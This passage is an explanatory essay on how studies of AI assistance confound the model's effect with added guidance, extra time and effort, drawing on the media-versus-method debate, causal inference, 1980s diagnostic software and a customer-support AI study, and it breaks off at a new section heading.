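# Separating AI capability from guidance, time and effort in studies of productivity and misuse risk

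## What is the difference between a tool and the way it is used?

Studies of AI assistance measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than without one. Economists and management researchers run these studies to find out whether the technology makes workers more productive. Safety researchers run them to estimate misuse risk, the danger that a model will help someone do serious harm, for instance by guiding a person with no laboratory training through work on a pathogen. Researchers in both fields give one group the model, withhold it from another, and compare the results. But the groups often differ in other ways too, such as how much guidance they get, how long they work and how hard they try. The result then combines the effects of the model and these other differences, and it takes more work to determine what the model contributed.

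Suppose an insurance company gives fifty claims handlers a chatbot and an hour's training in how to break a claim into steps, check the policy wording and draft a reply. Fifty others carry on as before. A month later, the first fifty are writing better letters in less time. The company wants to know whether to buy the chatbot for everyone. But a handler who checks the policy wording before drafting will probably write a better letter with or without a chatbot, so the training may explain most of the improvement. It's also possible that the chatbot explains all of it, or that neither would have helped much alone. The company can't tell from this comparison, because no handlers had only the training or only the chatbot.

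### Medium and method

Education researchers have argued over this problem for more than forty years, and they distinguish the medium from the method. The *medium* is the tool that delivers help, such as a chatbot, a search engine or a printed manual. The *method* is the kind of help it delivers, such as step-by-step guidance, feedback or a checklist. In the insurance example, the chatbot is a medium and the routine from the training hour is a method, which the company could just as well have printed on a card.

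The argument began in 1983, when the education researcher Richard Clark reviewed decades of studies that compared one teaching medium with another. He concluded that "media do not influence learning under any conditions", as Nathan and Robinson (2001) recount in *Considerations of Learning and Learning Research*. Clark compared a medium to a grocery truck. The choice of truck may change what delivery costs and how many people it reaches, but it doesn't change the nutrition of the households on its route. When pupils did better with a new medium, Clark argued that whoever built the new lesson had also changed the method or the content.

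Clark later turned this into a challenge, the replaceability test. A researcher takes a medium, or some feature of it, that seems to produce learning and looks for a different medium that could produce similar results for the same learners on the same task. If there is one, the cause must be something the two media share, which Clark held was the method. To meet the challenge, critics had to find, in a well-designed study, a medium that nothing else could replace.

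The insurance company could run a version of the test by giving a third group of handlers the routine on a printed card. If their letters were as good as the chatbot group's, the chatbot only delivered the routine. If their letters were worse, the chatbot added something the card could not. But Clark could then propose an experienced supervisor at the next desk who answered questions all day. The test is hard for any medium to pass because there is nearly always another way to deliver the same help, if cost is ignored.

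Kozma (1994) replied in *Will Media Influence Learning?* that a medium's capabilities make certain methods possible, so good design combines medium and method, and it makes little sense to separate them. One of Kozma's examples was ThinkerTools, a physics program in which sixth-graders used a joystick to push a dot around a screen and watched it move according to Newton's laws. Kozma argued that lesson designers need to know which conditions are enough to produce learning, and do not need to know whether other conditions would have produced it too.

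Clark and Kozma disagreed less than this suggests. Nathan and Robinson point out that both thought learners need support for the mental steps they can't yet take alone. Clark called that support method, while Kozma tied it to the medium. Their deeper disagreement was about what learning is. On Nathan and Robinson's reading, Clark saw it as taking in what an instructor transmits, and Kozma saw it as something the learner actively builds. But who was right makes little difference to someone running an experiment. If medium and method change together, the experiment can't support a claim about the medium alone, whether that is a mistake in the design, as Clark would have it, or a sign that the claim was badly framed, as Kozma would.

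### The same problem with chatbots

Each new classroom technology has brought more of these comparisons. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Buchner and Kerres, which found that 80% of studies of augmented reality in education compared media directly without enough control over method. Lawson's 2024 review of virtual reality in science teaching found adequate control of method and content in only 26% of comparisons.

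Early results for ChatGPT looked very good. In two 2025 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, Deng and colleagues reported an average benefit of 0.70 standard deviations across 62 studies, and Wang and Fan reported 0.87 for learning performance across 51. Taken at face value, these figures would put ChatGPT ahead of intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs built only for teaching. But the journal retracted Wang and Fan's article in April 2026 because discrepancies undermined confidence in its analysis. A separate reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, had found no evidence of a benefit after correcting for the tendency of journals to print positive results.

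But Lawson and colleagues went back to the underlying experiments. For each comparison between a ChatGPT group and a control group, they checked whether the two groups had the same teaching methods, the same amount of practice on the kind of task in the final test, and the same time to learn. Two people coded every article separately, and the team then settled their disagreements. The coders were lenient about teaching methods. They counted the methods as matched if both groups got some kind of feedback, even if one group got it from a teacher and the other from ChatGPT. They also didn't count ChatGPT's tailoring of answers to the student as a difference in method, since they regarded that as part of the tool.

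| Were the two groups alike? | Deng and colleagues' studies (yes / no / unclear) | Wang and Fan's studies (yes / no / unclear) |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods | 11 / 19 / 33 | 4 / 17 / 25 |
| Practice on the tested task | 14 / 6 / 28 | 15 / 4 / 17 |
| Time spent learning | 21 / 4 / 38 | 16 / 2 / 28 |
| All three | 6 / 20 / 37 | 3 / 17 / 26 |

The practice row covers only comparisons with a direct measure of learning, and the time row includes cases that the coders judged likely. The two columns overlap heavily because 31 of Wang and Fan's articles are also in the other set, so adding the columns together would be wrong.

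Only 6 of 63 comparisons in the first set, and 3 of 46 in the second, clearly met all three conditions. These low counts partly reflect poor reporting, so they don't prove that all the other comparisons were unfair. The largest group in both sets was the unclear comparisons, where the articles left out details needed to judge them. If every unclear comparison were sound, 43 of the 63 and 29 of the 46 would pass. The coders were also strict about time, and marked an article as unclear if it gave only a general description, such as four weeks for both groups.

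Where teaching methods were known to differ, though, the ChatGPT group got the extra help in 18 of 19 cases in the first set and 16 of 17 in the second. Typically, the students with ChatGPT got feedback or help with problems, while the control group got little or none. A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues matched the teaching methods more closely. Students learned an image-processing technique through dialogue, one group with ChatGPT and the other with a teacher trained to teach that way. Both groups could ask questions and get answers, so a difference in their scores would have been evidence about the effect of having ChatGPT answer instead of a teacher.

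These counts can't show whether the mismatches produced the gains. In the first set, 27 comparisons found that students learned significantly more with ChatGPT. The groups were clearly comparable in only one of these, while 11 had a known mismatch and 15 were unclear. But none of the nine comparisons that found no significant difference had clearly comparable groups either, so weak controls were common whatever the result. They leave open how much of the benefit came from ChatGPT, but don't prove that it had none.

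Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had reached a similar judgement by a shorter route. They set three conditions that a study must meet before anyone can interpret its effect:

- it describes precisely what the treatment group did with the tool
- it describes what the control group did instead
- its outcome is a valid sign of learning

Weidlich and colleagues then audited some of the experiments in the Deng meta-analysis and found that only a small minority met all three criteria. They concluded that the published averages might overstate or understate ChatGPT's benefit. Weidlich is also one of Lawson's co-authors, and both audits drew on the same pool of experiments, so the second is more a detailed extension of the first than an independent confirmation.

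Lawson and colleagues' condition about outcomes identifies a problem that matching the groups would not fix. In seven comparisons from the first set and eight from the second, they found that the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. In a translation experiment by Moneus and Al-Wasy, for example, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT while the other worked by hand. The scores therefore measure how well people translate with help rather than what they learned.

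### From the classroom to work and misuse

That last objection mostly disappears outside the classroom. An employer wants good letters and does not much care whether the handler could have written them unaided. A safety researcher worries about what a person can do in the lab with a chatbot's help. Studies in both settings should therefore measure how people perform with the tool.

Clark's argument also needs adjusting for studies of productivity. In a 1994 passage that the textbook chapter *The “Media Debate”* reproduces, Clark granted that media have important effects on "the cost or speed of learning". That is a small concession in a debate about how much pupils learn, but cost and speed are often what matters most in an office. A chatbot that gives people an old method in a tenth of the time a manual would take makes them more productive, even if the manual would have led to the same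 result.

*Uplift* is the change in what people achieve when they are given AI, relative to a stated comparison, so we still need to know what the comparison group received. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the tool misleads people or wastes their time. Researchers usually measure it with a *randomised trial*, in which they assign people to groups by chance. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran one with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who spent a day developing new product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI.

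Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in traits people already have, such as skill, experience and enthusiasm for new software. It doesn't equalize what the researchers give each group afterwards. If the insurance company had chosen its fifty handlers at random, they would still have received the training along with the chatbot.

The *control condition* is what the comparison group gets and may use. In the working paper that preceded the Procter & Gamble article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) used "control" for people working alone without AI. The *baseline* is the reference point for judging a result, and it need not be the control condition. People working alone with AI did better than people working alone without it, and about as well as two-person teams without it. The uplift is therefore positive against the first baseline and close to zero against the second, for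 the same people using the same AI. The result also bears on Clark's test, because a human colleague was a fair substitute for the AI on quality. It leaves open whether the colleague helped in the same way, and working with a colleague takes up a second person's working day.

Whether it is necessary to separate medium from method depends on the decision being made. Lawson and colleagues accept comparisons of whole packages, provided that the conclusion is also about the package. The insurance company can truthfully report that the chatbot and training together produced better results than having neither. If it plans to buy both for everyone, it may not need to know how much each contributed, but it does need to know this if it is considering keeping the training without the subscription.

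Misuse research usually informs decisions about whether to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards. Someone planning harm already has a search engine, so a comparison with people who have no resources at all would count everything a search could have found as the model's contribution. Many studies therefore use an *internet-only control*, a comparison group that may search the web but may not use AI models. This is closer to the real choice, but the groups still differ in both medium and method, because a search engine returns pages for the reader to sift, while a chatbot can set out the steps in order and answer the next question when something goes wrong.

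If a well-written manual would help novices just as much, withholding the model achieves less than it seems to, because the manual could still circulate. Clark's test is useful here, but it should count only substitutes that the person could actually get. A patient expert could replace the chatbot in almost any laboratory task, but most novices have no such expert to ask, so a model that fills this gap adds to the risk even though its method is old.

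## What does a comparison of people with and without AI measure?

To measure a chatbot's effect on one claims handler, the insurance company would have to watch that handler work through the same month twice, once with the chatbot and once without. Statisticians call the two results the handler's *potential outcomes*. If the handler would write Y(1) good letters with the chatbot and Y(0) without it, the chatbot's effect on that handler is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference directly, because the handler lives through the month only once.

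Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be badly misleading if the two groups already differed. Miguel Hernán and James Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of twenty members of Zeus's family, some of whom get a heart transplant. A table lists whether each person would die with the transplant and without it, which no real study could observe. Ten would die if everyone had the operation, and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. But of the 13 who actually had it, 7 died, compared with 3 of the 7 who didn't. The operation looks harmful, as it would if the sickest people were the most likely to get a new heart. In an office, the bias may well run the other way and make the chatbot look more helpful than it is. If handlers can choose whether to use it, the keenest probably will, and they may already have been writing the best letters.

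Random assignment removes this problem because it gives the two groups the same potential outcomes on average. The results of the group without the chatbot then show roughly what the other group would have done without it. Hernán and Robins call such groups *exchangeable*. If a research assistant swapped the lists and gave the chatbot to the wrong group, the result would be the same apart from chance.

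The company then learns the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over everyone, but not the effect on any one person. In the Zeus example, the average effect is zero because the transplant would save six people and kill six others. A chatbot with no average effect could likewise help some handlers and mislead others.

### What else comes with the chatbot

Y(1) is a single number only if there is one version of the treatment or every version leads to the same result. Researchers usually assume that one of these is true. In an example from Hernán and Robins, Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, so the effect of a transplant on Zeus has no definite value until somebody names the surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) point out in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* that the assumption also matters for interpreting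 randomised trials.

Access to AI can take many forms. People may differ in the model, interface, instructions and training they get, and in the habits they bring. Epidemiologists call a treatment with many possible implementations, such as "prevention of obesity", a *compound treatment*. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), by Hernán and VanderWeele, discusses how hard it is to base decisions on the estimated effect of such a treatment.

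Random assignment doesn't help with this. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) says that what researchers randomly assign "may not be precisely the treatment". When AI access comes with other changes, such as training or a new interface, the trial measures the combined effect of this *bundled treatment*.

Each handler at the insurance company has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of chatbot and training, and the company's comparison covers only two of them. Even with fifty thousand handlers, the company would know the combined effect of the chatbot and training very precisely, but not how much each contributed.

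A bundle can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers used an AI system through video, voice and text. It made false statements about details of the laboratory equipment, which confused people. The researchers thought the interface, which was less refined than those of public chatbots, had made some of the problems worse. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the model and its interface, and the same model might have helped more with a better interface.

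For most questions, it is a design flaw to give the AI group anything besides the AI that the control group doesn't get. Training is a partial exception. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers experienced in running uplift studies. One, who worked at an AI company, expected that a person who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. A study of what experienced users can do could reasonably give its AI group a lesson in using the chatbot, as a substitute for those six months. But if the lesson also covers how to do the task, as the insurance company's did, the control group needs that part too.

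### When AI changes how people work

Now suppose that the company trains nobody. It gives a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of the handlers and lets everyone work as long as they like. Some handlers with the chatbot finish early. Others, who would have given up on a difficult claim, keep going because they can always ask for another suggestion. The two groups now differ in their hours as well as their software, but the difference in hours is an effect of having the chatbot rather than something the experimenters added.

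An appetite suppressant causes weight loss by making people eat less. The weight loss is an effect of the drug, even though patients could have eaten less without it. Similarly, the *total effect* of AI is everything that changes because people were given it, including their time and effort, so it includes the extra hours they work and anything they achieve in them. The *model contribution* is the part of the total effect that remains when the study design holds guidance, time and effort equal.

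People in these trials nearly always know whether they have AI, and some may try harder because they expect it to help them finish. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers must choose whether to minimise this as a distortion or accept it as a feature of realistic use. The extra effort belongs in the total effect if people outside the study would have the same expectations, but not in a claim about what the model can do.

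Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, set out the mathematics. They call something that the treatment changes, and that in turn changes the outcome, a *mediator*. Here the mediator is hours of work. Let M(1) be the hours a handler would work with AI and M(0) the hours without it, and let Y now depend on both AI and hours. The total effect is then

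Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

To find how much of this comes from something other than the hours, the company would need Y(1, M(0)), the handler's result with AI after working only as long as they would have worked without it. A trial that assigns only AI, and not hours, can't show this, because it records a handler's result with AI only after the hours they worked with it, and nobody knows how long the same handler would have worked without it. Such a trial identifies the average total effect if AI is assigned at random, but can't divide that effect into a part that runs through hours and a part that doesn't. Imai and colleagues also worked out how much such a trial could reveal if the mediator and the outcome were both yes-or-no variables. The range of possible values for the part that runs through the mediator always included zero, so the data could not show whether that part helped or did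 harm.

Researchers can fix the mediator themselves. If everyone works exactly six hours, the difference between the groups is Y(1, 6) − Y(0, 6), called a *controlled direct effect*, which is the formal counterpart of the model contribution. A factorial trial, which assigns AI and the other ingredients separately, can measure this effect alongside the overall effect, as Acharya, Blackwell and Sen explain in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*.

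The controlled direct effect of AI, meaning its effect when everyone works the same fixed number of hours, can differ for each number of hours chosen. None of these effects may match the effect AI would have if people kept the hours they would have worked without it. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) separates these questions using a drug that gives patients headaches, so that they take aspirin, which also affects the outcome. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not show how the drug would perform if its makers removed the headache, because each patient would then take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. An office with a fixed six-hour limit needs the effect at six hours. If an office instead wants to know what AI would do if working habits stayed the same, the effect is harder to measure, because nobody can assign people with AI the hours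 they would have chosen without it.

Effort is harder to hold equal than time. Researchers can stop everyone after six hours, but they can't control how hard people concentrate. At best, they can give both groups the same pay and other reasons to try.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the share of a large group of novices who succeed at a difficult technical task.

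| Tools and guidance | Hours | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 6 | 20% |
| Search and a checklist | 6 | 30% |
| Search and a checklist | 10 | 35% |
| Search, a checklist and AI | 10 | 40% |
| Search and AI | 6 | 32% |

Suppose a trial compares people who have six hours and only search with people who have ten hours, AI and a checklist. The success rate is 20% in the first group and 40% in the second. The checklist alone adds 10 points, the four extra hours add 5, and the AI model adds the last 5. On this breakdown, AI accounts for a quarter of the gain, so saying that AI doubled the success rate would overstate its effect.

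The calculation could instead add AI first. Giving the model to people who have only search and six hours raises their success rate from 20% to 32%, a gain of 12 points. The checklist and the extra hours then add the remaining 8. Both calculations are correct and add up to the same 20 points, but AI accounts for more than half of the gain when it is added first.

They differ because the ingredients *interact*: the effect of one depends on whether the others are present. The checklist and extra hours together are worth 15 points without AI, but only 8 with it. Perhaps the checklist and the chatbot both stop people from skipping the same step, so whoever has one gets less from the other. If AI's 12 points and the 15 points from the rest were independent, the package would produce 27 points. It produces 20, so 7 points are available from either source, and the data give no reason to credit them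 to one over the other.

Imai and colleagues' formulas lead to the same two sums, 5 + 15 and 12 + 8, because a direct effect measured under one condition has to be paired with an indirect effect measured under the other. The two splits always agree only when the ingredients don't interact. Averaging the two answers would credit AI with 8.5 points, but this is a rule for dividing credit, and no group in the table gained 8.5 points. Interaction can also run in the opposite direction. If novices needed the checklist to ask the chatbot sensible questions, the chatbot would add more when introduced after the checklist than before it.

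Even this table is incomplete, because it covers only five of the eight possible combinations of AI, the checklist and extra time. It lacks figures for search alone over ten hours, AI with the checklist over six hours, and AI without the checklist over ten hours. So it can't show whether the effect of AI overlaps mainly with that of the checklist or that of the extra time.

Why the AI group worked longer matters as much as how much the extra hours helped. If the organisers gave that group a later deadline, the extra hours were part of the package it received along with AI. Suppose instead that both groups got the checklist and could stop whenever they liked, and that people without AI stopped after six hours while people with it stopped after ten. The trial would then compare 30% with 40%, so the total effect of AI would be 10 points, all of which AI caused. The model contribution with both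 groups at ten hours would be 5 points, and the effect of the whole package is 20. If a report used "the effect of AI" for all three, any of these numbers could be defended as the answer.

### Why adjusting for time afterwards can mislead

Most studies don't assign hours, but many could record them. Trying to hold time equal afterwards, by comparing only people who worked equally long or by controlling for hours in a statistical model, can undo the benefit of random assignment.

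Another invented trial has 100 people in each group. Half of each group are highly motivated and have a 30% chance of success. The other half have a 10% chance. Neither AI nor extra hours change anyone's chances, so 20% of each group succeed and the trial correctly finds no effect. Motivated people always work ten hours. The others work six hours without AI, but ten with it because it keeps them interested.

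Suppose researchers compare only the people who worked ten hours. Without AI, these are the 50 motivated people, and 30% of them succeed. With AI, they are all 100 people, and 20% succeed. AI appears to lower success by 10 points, but the rate is lower only because the group with AI also includes less motivated people. The researchers may never have measured this difference in motivation.

The error can also make AI look better than it is. Suppose AI instead lets motivated people finish in six hours, while the others take six hours with or without it. Among people who work for six hours, the AI group then includes everyone and succeeds 20% of the time, while the group without AI includes only the less motivated and succeeds 10% of the time. The comparison shows a 10-point gain even though AI made no one more likely to succeed.

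Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this bias can be any size and go in either direction. They also produced it in a real experiment. More than 1,200 people read a short biography of a judge on Colorado's supreme court and rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep the judge in office. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible pick for the US Supreme Court, which lowered support by 0.21 points on average.

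The researchers then adjusted for how far people thought the judge's politics were from their own, which they had asked about afterwards. The effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Among people who felt close to the judge, the endorsement even appeared to raise support, by 0.26 points. But hearing about Trump had made people think the judge was more conservative, so those who still felt close to the judge were more conservative than those who felt close without having heard about Trump. The two groups were therefore no longer comparable.

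Professional researchers often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 35 adjusted for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have changed. Researchers also make this mistake when they drop everyone in the AI group who never opened the chatbot. They cannot drop the same sort of people from the control group, because nobody there had a chatbot to open.

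Adjusting for things measured *before* assignment is safe, so a study could ask about motivation and experience on the first morning. This makes the comparison more precise, and it makes a later analysis of hours more believable, but only if the questions captured everything that affects both hours and success. Imai and colleagues add that the usual methods fail if AI changes one of those causes, even when the researchers have measured it. Confidence is a likely example, since a chatbot may raise it, and confident people may both work longer and make different decisions.

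Statisticians are looking for exceptions. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) examines what researchers can learn when the way a treatment changes an event is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. This would be hard to believe for hours of work, because AI's influence on how long people persist would have to be unrelated to how motivated they were.

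### When the total effect is enough

An employer might reasonably argue that if people do better work with AI, the company gains whether the improvement came from the model itself or from the longer hours it encouraged. A risk assessor could likewise argue that a novice's success at something dangerous matters whatever its cause. On this view, only academics need to separate out the model's contribution.

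The literature on multiple versions of treatment supports measuring the overall effect of access to AI, including the effect of any extra hours people work because they have it. VanderWeele and Hernán describe a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but can't choose the surgeon. The patient needs to know the average result across all the surgeons who might operate. A health service comparing surgery with radiation needs the same average, because the best surgeon can't perform every operation. Similarly, an employer has little control over how each employee uses a chatbot, and a safety researcher has none over how an attacker does. For them, removing the effect of the extra hours would give the wrong answer. A model that keeps a novice working until the experiment succeeds is more dangerous than one that lets the novice give up, even if both give equally good advice.

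But the defence works only when the decision is well specified. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift isn't well defined until researchers describe the threat, including who the person is, what they want and what resources they have. An average over many ways of using AI applies only where people use it in a similar mix of ways. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) states this condition for treatments in general.

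In misuse research, this condition is most likely to fail on motivation. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. Suppose AI helps volunteers partly by keeping them at the task for ten hours instead of six. A determined attacker might have worked ten hours anyway. In the first invented example, such an attacker who also had the checklist would go from 35% to 40%, a gain of 5 points, while the total effect for volunteers with the same checklist was 10 points. The total effect would therefore overstate the uplift for this attacker, although it is real for the volunteers.

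An employer has to pay for the extra hours. Suppose staff have 60 paid hours to spend on separate tasks like the one in the first example. With search alone, they can make ten attempts and succeed at two. With AI, the checklist and ten hours per task, they can make only six attempts and succeed at 2.4 on average. This package doubles the success rate but raises the number of successes by only a fifth. AI alone, at six hours a task, would bring 3.2 successes, and the checklist alone would bring 3. So an employer needs to know the package's total cost as well as its total effect. An attacker who needs only one success and doesn't have to pay for the time can ignore this calculation.

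The checklist is a more basic problem for the defence. At six hours it provides 10 of the 12 points that AI provides, and it costs almost nothing to print. An employer who knows only that AI beats search will buy the subscription without learning that the checklist would have done nearly as well. This is Clark's replaceability test with prices added. The trial estimated the total effect correctly, but it compared only two of the employer's three options. A risk assessor who ignores a manual already in circulation makes the same mistake of leaving out an alternative.

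The total effect of a package isn't enough to support claims about the model itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a template for stating results, in which researchers name the people and the task, what they assigned, what they compared it with, how much the outcome changed and over what period. In this form, the first invented trial found that novices with AI, a checklist and ten hours had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than novices with search and six hours. This doesn't show that the model doubles success, because the checklist and extra time may also have contributed.

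The difference matters when a company is about to release a better model and wants to know whether uplift will rise. If the checklist and the hours produced most of the earlier gain, a stronger model might add little, or it might make the checklist unnecessary. The trial of the package can't show which would happen. A new trial could compare the two models among people with the same guidance and hours. Any difference in success would then be evidence about the models, at least for people with that much guidance and time.

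## How much of the gain at work comes from guidance rather than the model?

This question arose in British hospitals in the 1980s over a computer program that helped doctors diagnose acute abdominal pain. Such pain may come from appendicitis, which calls for prompt surgery, or from something that will clear up on its own, and the first doctor to examine the patient is often junior. The program, first reported by researchers in Leeds in 1972, compared each new patient's symptoms with data on thousands of earlier patients and calculated the probability of each diagnosis. It was far simpler than a chatbot, but it too was introduced along with other changes to how its users worked.

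Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, followed 16,737 patients at eight centres, before and after the centres introduced the diagnostic program. The first doctor's diagnosis matched the final one in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Surgeons also performed far fewer unnecessary operations.

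But doctors could use the program only after someone had recorded the patient's details on a structured form, and some doctors also received feedback on their own performance. Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the forms, the feedback and the computer by dividing 112 doctors at four of the hospitals into four groups. One group had only the forms, one had the forms and the computer, one had the forms and feedback, and one had all three.

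| What the doctors had | Correct initial diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None of the aids (earlier period) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more at every hospital |

The forms alone raised accuracy by 11 points, and the computer added about 8 more. On these figures, the forms accounted for more than half of the combined improvement, although the two contributions were about equal in a regression analysis. In the invented example earlier, AI's share depended on whether it was added before or after the checklist. Here the forms had to come first, because the program needed the information on them.

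### The checklist effect

Researchers in medical informatics, which studies information technology in health care, call what the forms did the checklist effect. *Checklist Effect*, a glossary entry from the software company DistillerSR, defines it as the improvement in medical decisions that comes from collecting data more completely and in a more structured way. Charles Friedman and Jeremy Wyatt's textbook *Evaluation Methods in Biomedical Informatics* recommends having both groups collect the same data in the same way, so that both benefit from the form but only one gets the computer's advice.

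A form might help by reminding a tired doctor to ask about something, or just by prompting the doctor to record an answer. Adams and colleagues counted a case with no initial diagnosis as an error, and such cases fell from 14% to 2%, which explains part of the gain. They also thought the whole package had left inexperienced doctors "stimulated and motivated towards doing the work correctly". If so, the package changed the doctors' effort as well as the guidance they had.

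The accuracy figure for doctors without forms came from an earlier period, so other changes over time could have contributed to the difference. In 1992, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter, two of whom had co-written the first study, published a randomised test of how much forms achieved without the computer's advice. Some doctors worked unaided, and the others had one of three combinations of decision support. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (2006) gives the results for all 5,193 patients. Unaided doctors admitted 42.8% of them to hospital, while the rates in the three aided groups ranged from 34.2% to 38.5%. The smallest reduction was half the largest, so forms alone achieved at least half of the largest reduction, whichever of the three groups used them.

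The aided doctors also identified more of the true cases (42.4% to 47.9%, compared with 28.4%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The review found no evidence that the groups differed in burst appendixes or unnecessary operations. That makes it harder to credit the computer or the forms with the large falls in the first study, since a before-and-after comparison would also reflect any other changes at the hospitals.

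De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, came close to running Clark's replaceability test. Doctors who used forms and got the computer's opinion on their patients did better than doctors who used forms alone. But doctors who used forms and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who got the computer's opinion, so teaching could provide the same benefit without a computer commenting on each patient. The groups worked in different periods, however, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

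Graham Sutton thought the program accounted for little of the improvement in patient care. In 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, clinicians were right 65% of the time, the original program 48% to 59%, and an amended version 56% to 62%. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A separate review, Sutton's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), attributed much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback. But the program's low accuracy doesn't prove that its advice was worthless, because a second opinion can be useful even if it's less accurate than the first, as long as it is wrong about different patients.

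Forms don't always help either. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) describes a Swedish hospital that introduced a structured schedule for examining these patients. Doctors' preliminary diagnoses were correct in 54% of cases with the schedule, compared with 58% the year before. This was also a before-and-after comparison, but it's a reason not to assume that just any checklist would have produced the British gains.

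The price of each aid also matters. Under the assumptions of the 2006 review, a paper checklist was 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer tool. Three of the reviewers argued in *Decision tools in health care* (Liu, Wyatt and Altman, 2006) that researchers should compare computer tools with paper ones as well as with ordinary practice. By 2006, hospitals hardly used the Leeds program.

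### Copying the best customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study of generative AI, covered 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a software company. An AI tool followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The study had no comparison group that got guidance on paper instead. The tool used a model from the GPT-3 family, and most of the agents who got it did so in late 2020 and early 2021, so the size of the gain reflects the AI of that time. But the study has unusually good evidence on how the tool helped.

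The company gave agents the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare how agents' work changed after they got it with changes over the same months among agents still waiting. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between agents and for anything that affected all of them at once, such as a busy season. It is less reliable than random assignment, because agents who got the tool early might have been about to improve anyway.

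On average, customer support agents with access to the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The 2023 working paper had reported an average gain of 14%, with a gain of 34% for novices and low-skilled agents and very little for the most experienced and skilled. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

This pattern makes sense because the developers trained the tool on past conversations, with information on which agents were the company's best performers, so its suggestions tended to resemble what those agents would write. New agents could learn a lot from these suggestions, while top performers saw suggestions similar to what they already wrote.

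The agents' messages fit this explanation, since low-skilled agents wrote more like high-skilled agents after the tool arrived. This evidence is only suggestive, because agents who simply sent the suggested replies would also start to sound like the best agents, whether or not the best agents' methods made them faster.

The tool's unexpected outages are more informative. During them, agents who had been using the tool had to write everything themselves, but they still dealt with customers faster than before they ever had it. The benefit was larger for those who had used it longer, so they had learned something they could use without it. Outages were rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, but agents could hardly have chosen when they happened.

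In Clark's terms, the agents had picked up a method, and the AI was the medium that delivered it. Scripts or coaching might have delivered it as well. Some evidence suggests that other media can spread good practice in similar jobs. Sandvik, Saouma, Seegert and Stanton (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran an experiment without AI at a sales call centre. They encouraged agents to ask a randomly chosen colleague for advice in structured meetings. Sales rose by more than 24% on average, and the benefit lasted well after the experiment ended.

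Selling and solving software problems are different jobs, so the two percentages don't show that meetings would beat the tool. But they make it hard to argue that only AI could have spread the best agents' habits. A company that compared the tool with no intervention might never have learned that an hour of conversation between colleagues could have some of the same effect.

There are also good reasons to think that scripts would have fallen short. A script has to anticipate the customer's problem, and the agent has to find the right page while the customer waits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which individual agents had seldom seen but which appeared often enough in the company's records for the tool to make useful suggestions. A short script would leave these problems out, and they would be hard to find in a long manual. A coach could handle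 them, but no company can afford one for every conversation. Good agents may also be unable to explain what they do well, whereas the tool could draw on what they had written.

The 15% gain is therefore the combined effect of a language model and a record of the company's best work, since the agents still waiting for the tool had neither. To separate the two, the company could have given another group only a searchable library of the top agents' replies, and perhaps some coaching. The model's contribution would be the tool users' remaining gain over that group, which might have been small for common problems and large for rarer ones.

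### Training people to use AI

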